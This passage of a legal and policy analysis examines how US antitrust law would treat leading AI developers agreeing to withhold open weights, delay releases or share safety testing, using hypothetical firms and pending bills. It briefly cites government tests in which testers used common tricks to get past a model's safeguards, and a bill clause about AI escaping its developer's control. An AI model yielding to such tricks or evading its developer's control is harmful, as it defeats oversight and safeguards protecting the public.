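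The promise would not be exclusionary towards Willow, which would gain customers from Alder and Birch. It could more plausibly be exclusionary towards start-ups that use the published models to compete with the five's products. But the five would be withholding the weights from everyone, not just their competitors. Exclusion would be easier to prove if they continued to give the weights to companies they had invested in.

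If Alder and Birch had already decided to stop publishing for their own reasons, the agreement might make no difference to anyone. It could still be illegal under the per se rule, but customers who sued for damages would struggle to show that it had cost them anything.

#### Cloud companies refuse outsiders' models

An agreement with the cloud companies would be the clearest case of exclusion. Willow could still publish its models, but most customers rent computers to run them, and the large cloud companies would turn those customers away. The cloud companies might have their own reasons to cooperate. aicentral reports that Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI, and that Amazon and Alphabet also hold large stakes in AI developers. A cloud company with such a stake gains when customers give up an outsider's free model and buy access to that developer's closed model.

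The five might argue that Willow had trained its models on the output of theirs. Amodei has complained about such copying by Chinese developers. This argument resembles the dress makers' and would probably fail for the same reason. The five could sue Willow if it broke the law or its contracts, but they could not ask the cloud companies to punish it for them.

A court would probably apply the per se rule if the cloud companies were as important to Willow as *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* requires. If Willow's customers could easily use smaller cloud companies or their own machines, the court might apply the rule of reason instead, and the plaintiff would then have to show how much business Willow had lost. Either way, the developers are most likely to lose this version of the case. A cloud company that decided on its own to refuse one demonstrably dangerous model would be in a much better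 position.

#### An independent test decides

Suppose instead that the five agree not to publish the weights of any model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Independent experts run the test, any developer may use it, and cloud companies remain free to host any model. A court would probably apply the rule of reason. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, has urged the federal agencies to apply that standard to safety testing by competitors in most cases.

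The design of the test would still matter. Felstead discusses a scheme by Alaga and Schuett in which several developers each contract separately with the same auditor. If one developer's model fails, the others must also pause work on similar models. He thinks an independent auditor and objective tests would give the developers an argument for the rule of reason, but he warns that the scheme could work like a joint limit on output. The five would be safer if each result affected only the model tested, so that Birch would have no reason to wait if Alder's model failed.

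The five could also misuse the test to exclude Willow. If the test cost $2 million, Alder would hardly notice, but Willow might have to spend a fifth of a $10 million budget. The five might choose questions on which their own models do well, or persuade customers and governments to require a pass. *Allied Tube* suggests that a court would consider whether independent experts set the pass mark and published their reasons, and whether Willow could appeal. A lower fee for small developers would also help.

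The five developers would find it hardest to explain why they needed a binding promise, since the experts could publish the results and leave each developer to decide what to do. The five might reply that a developer under competitive pressure would ignore a bad result, but that is close to the engineers' argument that competition is unsafe. A more promising reply would be that customers trust a test more if developers have committed to respecting it. If the test were fair, the five would have a reasonable but uncertain chance of winning.

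#### Everyone waits 12 months

A fixed delay is much harder to defend as a safety standard because it applies to all models, including those that nobody considers dangerous. It also resembles the American carmakers' alleged agreement to introduce pollution controls at the same time. Alder could no longer win customers by publishing a model before Birch, and start-ups would always have to build on older models. A court might well apply the per se rule, and the five would probably lose under a quick look too.

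The five would say that defenders need time to fix weaknesses. But a hold adds little protection once an outsider catches up, so the plaintiff could argue for a shorter hold that covered only dangerous models. The five would have trouble explaining why they chose 12 months for every model.

A short delay to address a specific danger would be far easier to justify. If the five discovered that their new models could all exploit the same flaw in hospital software, they might agree to wait 30 days while the manufacturer repaired it. This would still be an agreement between competitors, but its clear purpose and time limit would make a judge more likely to see it as part of a legitimate joint effort.

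Felstead points out a problem with all binding agreements of this kind. For a pause to work, developers need firm commitments, ways to check on each other and consequences for cheating, but these features also help a plaintiff prove the agreement and its terms. A company's lawyers might advise against even a promise they expected to defend successfully, because the case could take years and a company that lost would have to pay private plaintiffs three times the damage it had caused.

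### What the FTC's 2024 texts would add

The July 2024 staff post and Khan's speech do not bind any court, but a start-up suing the five could quote them in its complaint. Khan's points about entry costs and sudden price rises would help the start-up explain what it had lost and why an API was not a full substitute. It could also argue that the five knew how important open weights were to their competitors, since the FTC's chair had said so publicly.

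The start-up could not rely on these forecasts and policy arguments to prove that the agreement harmed competition. Evidence rules let courts use some factual findings from official investigations, but a blog post and a speech do not fit that description well. The start-up would do better to produce its own bills, evidence from hosting companies, and an economist's estimate of what customers would have paid if Alder and Birch had kept publishing.

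The five could quote the same officials' warnings about criminal use of open models to show that they had not invented the dangers of publishing weights for the lawsuit. But the officials' examples, such as scams and voice cloning, are harms that much weaker models can already cause, so these examples do not explain why the five withheld their best models.

If the FTC itself sued under Section 5, the five could cite those warnings and the removal of the staff post. Neither would stop the FTC from bringing a case, and a staff warning about scams does not permit competitors to agree on a response. The five's own messages would matter much more. An email from Alder explaining which model worried its researchers, and why, would help the defence, but an email complaining that Birch's free model was taking Alder's customers would help the plaintiff more than anything the FTC published in 2024.

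## Exemptions and clearances for agreed release limits

Before Alder, Birch, Cedar, Elm and Fir make any agreement about their weights, they could seek protection from lawsuits by asking an antitrust agency to clear the plan, fitting it under an existing statute, or asking Congress for a new one. Most of these routes suit shared safety testing much better than an agreement to withhold weights.

| Route | What it gives the developers | Whether it covers a promise not to publish weights |
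|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | The Justice Department says whether it currently plans to sue | Only if the department approves, and customers can still sue |
| FTC advisory opinion | The FTC says whether it objects to the plan | Only if the FTC approves, and customers can still sue |
| Research and standards statute | Rule-of-reason treatment and lower damages | No, if it concerns models that each developer built alone |
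| Defense Production Act | A defence in court for agreements that the president initiates | Possibly, if national defence requires it |
| Schiff-Banks bill (not law) | An exemption for agreements that reduce listed security risks | Yes, if the developers prove that security was their real purpose |

### Clearance from an agency

Companies planning a joint project can describe it to the Justice Department's Antitrust Division and ask whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The division answers in a business review letter. In 2000, for example, it told the Electric Power Research Institute that it would not challenge a programme for energy companies to share information about cyber threats. The FTC gives advisory opinions for the same purpose. If the commissioners issue one, the FTC will not act against a company for relying on it in good faith until they withdraw it. The commissioners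 remain free to disagree with an opinion issued by FTC staff.

The five could probably get clearance for a shared method of testing models. A promise not to publish weights would be much harder to clear, because officials would have to give written approval to a limit on supply that a court might find illegal under the per se rule. Even a favourable letter would commit only the agency that sent it, and a customer or a state attorney general could still sue. Courts may find an agency's guidance persuasive, as Mondaq notes, but they do not have to follow it.

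The agencies also often need months to answer a request, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. If the five wanted to hold back their models for 30 days while a manufacturer repaired hospital software, the repair would be finished before the agency's letter arrived, even though this is the kind of agreement an agency would find easiest to approve.

Talking to officials is quicker. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Antitrust Division, said in September 2026 that anyone at a leading AI developer who had a concern "would get a meeting". The developer would learn the department's view but would have nothing to show a judge.

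### The guidelines that the agencies withdrew

Until December 2024, a company's lawyers could also consult the *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, which the FTC and the Justice Department had published in 2000. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in the last weeks of the Biden administration without replacing them. According to aicentral, Ferguson blamed the withdrawal on "spite and resentment" and complained that it left businesses unsure of their legal position.

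The withdrawal hurt plans for joint testing more than any plan to withhold weights. The guidelines had described safety zones in which the agencies would not normally sue. The main one covered collaborations whose members together held no more than 20% of the market, and the five developers hold 85%. The safety zones also excluded agreements that were illegal per se, so they would have given the five developers' lawyers little reassurance.

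In February 2026, the two agencies asked the public what new guidelines should contain. Omeed Assefi, the Antitrust Division's acting head, told a conference in March that "clear, stable guidance" was critical to enforcement (Eichelberger, 2026, *US DOJ working to make antitrust guidance on collaborations clearer, Assefi says*). The comment period closed in May. RAND, the Mercatus Center and several other organisations asked for guidance specifically on AI. The International Center for Law & Economics proposed a 25% market-share threshold for research collaborations, which would still leave out the five.

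The agencies had not issued a replacement by July. In September, Woodward said the Justice Department was considering guidance on AI safety. Antitrust experts were still asking for that guidance in mid-November, when they contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026).

Woodward alluded to the 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity, which several experts have suggested as a template. The statement does not address whether competitors may discuss when to release a product. Mondaq considers such discussions much closer to what antitrust law forbids than sharing technical facts about threats. Similar guidance would let Alder warn Birch that a new model can help build a weapon, but each would then have to decide alone whether to publish.

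### Statutes that already exist

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects competitors that do research together. Courts must judge a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason. If its members notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing, a winning plaintiff can recover only its actual losses instead of three times as much. If the five gave this notice for a joint testing laboratory and a court found that the laboratory illegally cost customers $200 million, they would owe $200 million rather than $600 million, before interest and legal fees.

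The act would not help them withhold weights, because its definition of a joint venture excludes agreements that restrict how members distribute their own products. If the five trained a model together, the act might cover an agreement on how to license it. But it would not cover a promise by Birch not to publish a model it had built alone. Holland & Knight likewise finds that the act only partly protects agreements on the pace of AI development.

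In 2004, Congress extended the act to organisations that write technical standards, but not to the companies that take part in them. The organisation must also be open, balance different interests and hear appeals, so a group run by the largest developers' executives would struggle to qualify. If a qualifying organisation wrote a test for dangerous capabilities, the act could protect it for doing so, but would not protect the five for agreeing with each other to obey the result.

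Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers more protection, giving companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the president initiated. The attorney general must first consult the FTC's chair and find that the agreement serves a national-defence objective that a less restrictive arrangement could not reasonably achieve. President Trump has authorised such agreements for munitions and nuclear energy in his second term, according to Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight*.

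A president could plausibly treat the spread of models that help build weapons as a matter of national defence, so Section 708 might cover a promise to withhold weights. No published court decision has settled its scope. But the five could not start the process themselves, and this White House has promoted open-weight models. The government would also normally have to publish the agreement, so start-ups could at least learn why the supply of models had ended.

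### The Schiff-Banks bill

A new statute could directly protect agreements to limit releases. On July 23, 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate, and two members sponsored it in the House. The bill would exempt companies from antitrust law when they share information and assistance about listed security risks, or when they agree to reduce those risks by "delaying or otherwise limiting the release" of AI, or its development, training or use.

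A promise not to publish weights limits a release, so it could fall under the second exemption. The five would have to send the Justice Department written notice beforehand, describing the specific risk and what they meant to restrict, but they would not have to wait for approval. If someone sued, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that no more than an "insubstantial part" of the agreement served any other purpose. That defence could fail if their internal emails discussed lost customers.

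The five would find it fairly easy to name a listed risk if their models could help someone make a biological or cyber weapon. But two other risks on the list could fit much less dangerous open-weight models. One is that China, Russia, North Korea or Iran might deploy an AI system in a way that seriously threatens US national security. Anyone in those countries can download published weights. The other is that a developer might lose much of its ability to monitor the AI, restrict access to it or shut it down, which happens whenever a developer publishes weights. The bill's sponsors probably meant AI that escapes its developer's control, and a court might read the clause that way, but the wording also allows the broader reading.

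The bill is also unclear about boycotts. The exemption for sharing information does not permit price fixing, dividing up markets, monopolisation or boycotts, but the bill does not repeat this for agreed limits on release. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), from the Office of Senator Adam Schiff, lists boycotts without qualification among conduct that would stay illegal. The bill also does not limit the second exemption to the companies' own models. If the five and the large cloud companies agreed not to host Willow's models, they could argue that they were limiting the "deployment" of AI for security reasons.

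Courts read antitrust exemptions narrowly, so that argument might well fail. The senators could remove the doubt by applying the ban on boycotts to both exemptions and limiting the second to models the companies themselves control.

The Justice Department could ask a court to stop an agreement if the companies failed to prove their purpose, or if the department showed that the agreement would probably increase security risks overall. It might argue, for example, that a long hold would leave companies such as Hugging Face without a good model to run when they were attacked. But the notice would be confidential, and the department could use it only to decide whether to seek an injunction. A start-up might never learn that an agreement had covered the model it was waiting for, though it could still sue over any conduct outside the exemption.

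Just Security considers these safeguards strong enough to make abuse highly unlikely. That judgement comes from supporters of the bill, who had developed a similar proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which also advised the sponsors. Google supports the bill too. In the sponsors' announcement, a Google executive praised it for helping companies share threat intelligence and work on standards, but did not mention agreed delays (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026).

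The Senate sent the bill, S. 5105, to its Judiciary Committee, according to wtfvote.us' *A bill to establish the applicability of antitrust laws* (2026). In September, Bloomberg reported, citing one unnamed person, that lawmakers had added it to the annual defence bill, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. Congress was still negotiating the defence bill's contents on December 1, when Lau and colleagues published their roundup. If the exemption does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

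### What the companies asked for

In September 2026, Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, interpreted this as a request for permission to discuss joint limits on the pace of development, and listed Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among those who quickly endorsed a version of the idea. A waiver for conversations would let the five discuss withholding their weights, but would not necessarily protect them if they then agreed to do so.

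By October, reports described a larger request. On October 7, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. An exemption for slowing development would apply to open weights only if its terms also covered limits on release.

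The companies' positions differed. OpenAI's lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company did not think it needed a waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google. Those talks seemed to be more about cooperating on safety than about a joint slowdown, so Lehane and Amodei may have been thinking of different things.

Ferguson reacted at Georgetown University on September 15. The Indian Express reported him saying that companies asking for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time set off "all of my alarm bells". Mondaq also attributes the "moat-digging" remark to him, though Koenig's headline presents it as the administration's view. A moat here is anything that keeps competitors from attacking a company's position.

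His objection to combining regulation with an exemption is a good one. If regulation made it expensive for Willow to enter the market, competition among the five would still protect customers. If the five stopped competing, Willow could win those customers. Regulation and an exemption together could remove both protections. The objection is weaker against a company that asks only for an exemption, or against rules that spare small developers.

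Khan, Ferguson's Democratic predecessor, also saw no need for special treatment. She wrote on September 14 that existing laws could deal with dangerous or defective products and that AI was not exempt from them. Jonathan Kanter, who had signed the 2024 joint statement with her, said that "legitimate collaboration" on safety did not need an exemption because antitrust law did not prohibit it.

The companies' lawyers have evidently been less confident. Chris Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's executive director, testified that antitrust concerns had made its members cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation. They had not discussed how to counter it. The members had announced in April that they would share information about such copying, so their caution limited how they could use an existing arrangement.

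Kanter and Meserole can both be right if companies are too cautious about things the law already allows. Guidance would solve much of that problem. But companies' lawyers have good reason to worry about agreements to delay a release. Just Security accepts that such an agreement could be illegal per se, and that public safety arguments tend to fail even under the rule of reason. Developers would therefore need an exemption mainly for agreements to delay releases, the kind of cooperation officials trust least.

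Agreed release limits could plausibly be justified in some cases. The government currently asks for up to 30 days to assess a new model before release. If 90 days would make the assessment much better, each developer might be willing to wait, but only if its competitors waited too. The same problem arises when several companies have similar models and want to limit early access to trusted customers, because a Chinese developer that can distil one of the models does not need access to the others. The government could solve the first problem without an exemption by requiring every developer to wait 90 days.

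Some opponents doubted the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request "a ruse". Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few companies with the same commercial interests would write the rules behind the waiver. Members of Congress also questioned whether the waiver would strengthen the largest companies, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

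The experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in November were calmer but mostly reached the same conclusion. The most common view was that companies needed guidance rather than an exemption, and one expert asked for "prompt (!)" answers to requests for business review letters. Another thought new technology would soon make Congress's rules obsolete, whereas an agency could easily amend its guidance. The same expert did not want agencies to weigh safety against competition, because the Supreme Court's decision about the engineers arguably forbids it. Only one of the published answers was open to an exemption. The Chamber did not say which expert gave which answer, and there were too few answers to represent the profession, but the experts had different politics.

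### Open weights as the price of protection

The Schiff-Banks bill would give developers an exemption without requiring them to give customers anything in return. The Manhattan Institute's October 2026 plan would offer an antitrust safe harbor, meaning legal protection, for cooperation on safety and against theft and distillation. To claim it, a developer would have to commit to a predictable schedule of open-weight releases, each subject to an independent risk test.

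The trade would make voluntary publication an obligation. Khan had praised developers that published their weights but had no way to make them continue. Under the institute's plan, Alder could still keep its best model private and work with Birch on security, but it would have to keep supplying weaker models that others could download. If it stopped, the natural penalty would be losing its protection. The safe harbor therefore would not cover an agreement among the five never to publish any weights, but it could cover a short joint hold on their most dangerous models.

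The main beneficiaries would be start-ups and hosting companies, which could plan around the next release, and hospitals and public bodies that want to run a model themselves but are wary of Chinese ones. The institute cites US government tests from 2025 in which DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used common tricks to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss resisted attempts to hijack it at least as well as any DeepSeek model, so open-weight models need not have weak security.

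Willow might do worse, because it would no longer be one of the few American developers to publish its models and would have to compete with free models from five much richer companies. It could build on those models only if their licences allowed it, so the plan would need rules on licence terms. Without them, Alder could meet its schedule by releasing a model whose licence forbids using it to compete with Alder.

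The developers could also meet the schedule by releasing models too weak to affect competition. A model much weaker than GLM-5.2, for example, would give customers little they could not already get. A better rule would require each release to match the best open-weight model from any other developer. Even then, if testing took three months, a model that matched its competitors at the start might be out of date by the time anyone could download it.

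A developer that would rather not publish its model may want it to fail the tests, whereas the danger with an ordinary safety standard is that the five will choose a test that Willow's models fail. If a developer whose model failed could withhold it and keep the safe harbor, it could lobby for very strict tests and be protected without publishing. If it lost the safe harbor instead, the evaluators would be under pressure to pass dangerous models, and the developer would lose its right to cooperate just when it had found a danger that warranted cooperation.

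A sensible compromise would be to let a developer whose model fails the evaluation keep its protection if it publishes a weaker model that passes by a fixed date. The evaluators would also have to be financially independent of the five developers, since an evaluator that depends on them for income has a reason to give them the result they want.

Sometimes no model will be both useful and safe enough to publish. The plan works best while foreign developers keep publishing strong models, because releasing an American equivalent then adds little risk. If Chinese developers stopped, American releases would become the main source of new open capabilities, and each one would need a much stronger safety case.

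The institute's condition that released models must not expose their developers' most valuable technology would limit the releases further. The leading developers keep even their older models closed, partly because they fear distillation, which the safe harbor is supposed to help them prevent. Publishing a strong model would expose some of what they were cooperating to protect.

A common schedule could itself weaken competition. If the five developers all published models of the same quality on the same day, none would gain by doing better, much as when carmakers agreed not to clean exhaust beyond what the law required. Congress could avoid this by setting a minimum and forbidding the developers to discuss how far each would exceed it.

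Developers also have to want the safe harbor enough to promise open weights in return. OpenAI has said it can hold its safety talks without a waiver, and clear guidance from the agencies would let other companies do more without one. The trade may therefore offer developers little if it covers only sharing information about threats. They would have more reason to accept it if it also protected agreed delays, but Ferguson and others distrust that protection most. If Congress passes the Schiff-Banks exemption without conditions, developers will have no reason to promise any open weights.
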